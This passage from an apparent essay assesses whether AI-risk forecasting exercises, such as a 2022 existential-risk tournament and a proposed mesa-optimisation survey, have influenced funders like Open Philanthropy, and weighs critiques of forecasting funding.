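The best public example of a forecasting exercise influencing a funder is Open Philanthropy's call for proposals for benchmarks that measure how well AI agents perform demanding real-world tasks. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, launched the call in late 2023 and closed it in July 2024 after awarding $25 million. The announcement cited the 2022 existential-risk tournament, whose participants had broadly agreed about how fast AI would improve on existing benchmarks but not about the danger. Rosenberg says the institute was told that the tournament played a role in the decision to launch the call.

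The tournament helped by showing that the existing benchmarks could not settle the argument, so the funder paid for ones that might, although no probability had crossed a threshold. This suggests that the disagreements in a mesa-optimisation survey could be as useful as its pooled forecasts. But some of the evidence for the tournament's influence comes from the organisation that ran it. Open Philanthropy also gave other reasons for the call, so it might have issued the call without the tournament.

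Rosenberg mentions other cases, including advice to leading AI companies on their policies for scaling up models, advice to US national security officials and research commissioned by Coefficient Giving. Most of the details are confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether the forecasts changed anything or whether any changes were good. One commenter suspected that the advice had made company policies worse because superforecasters had underestimated the risk of extinction from AI.

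The essay *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, whose writer was once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, argues against such work in general. It estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and finds little sign that this has improved decisions. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, written by a practitioner, adds that even organisations that champion forecasting struggle to use it for their own grants. Rosenberg replies that forecasting is closer to think-tank research or public statistics, whose benefits are spread widely and hard to measure. That is true, but the same argument would excuse almost all researchers from showing results, and a commenter rightly said that those who receive the money should provide the evidence.

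There seems to be no documented case of a funder changing what it paid for because of an expert probability about mesa-optimisation, or about anything else inside a model. Organisers could use their own survey to test whether this happens. Before the survey begins, two or three funders would write down which projects they plan to support and what they would do if the planning question came out at 10%, 30% or 60%. A year after the results, anyone could compare those statements with the grants the funders made. If the funders' plans are the same at all three figures, the organisers will know before inviting any respondents that these funders don't need the survey.
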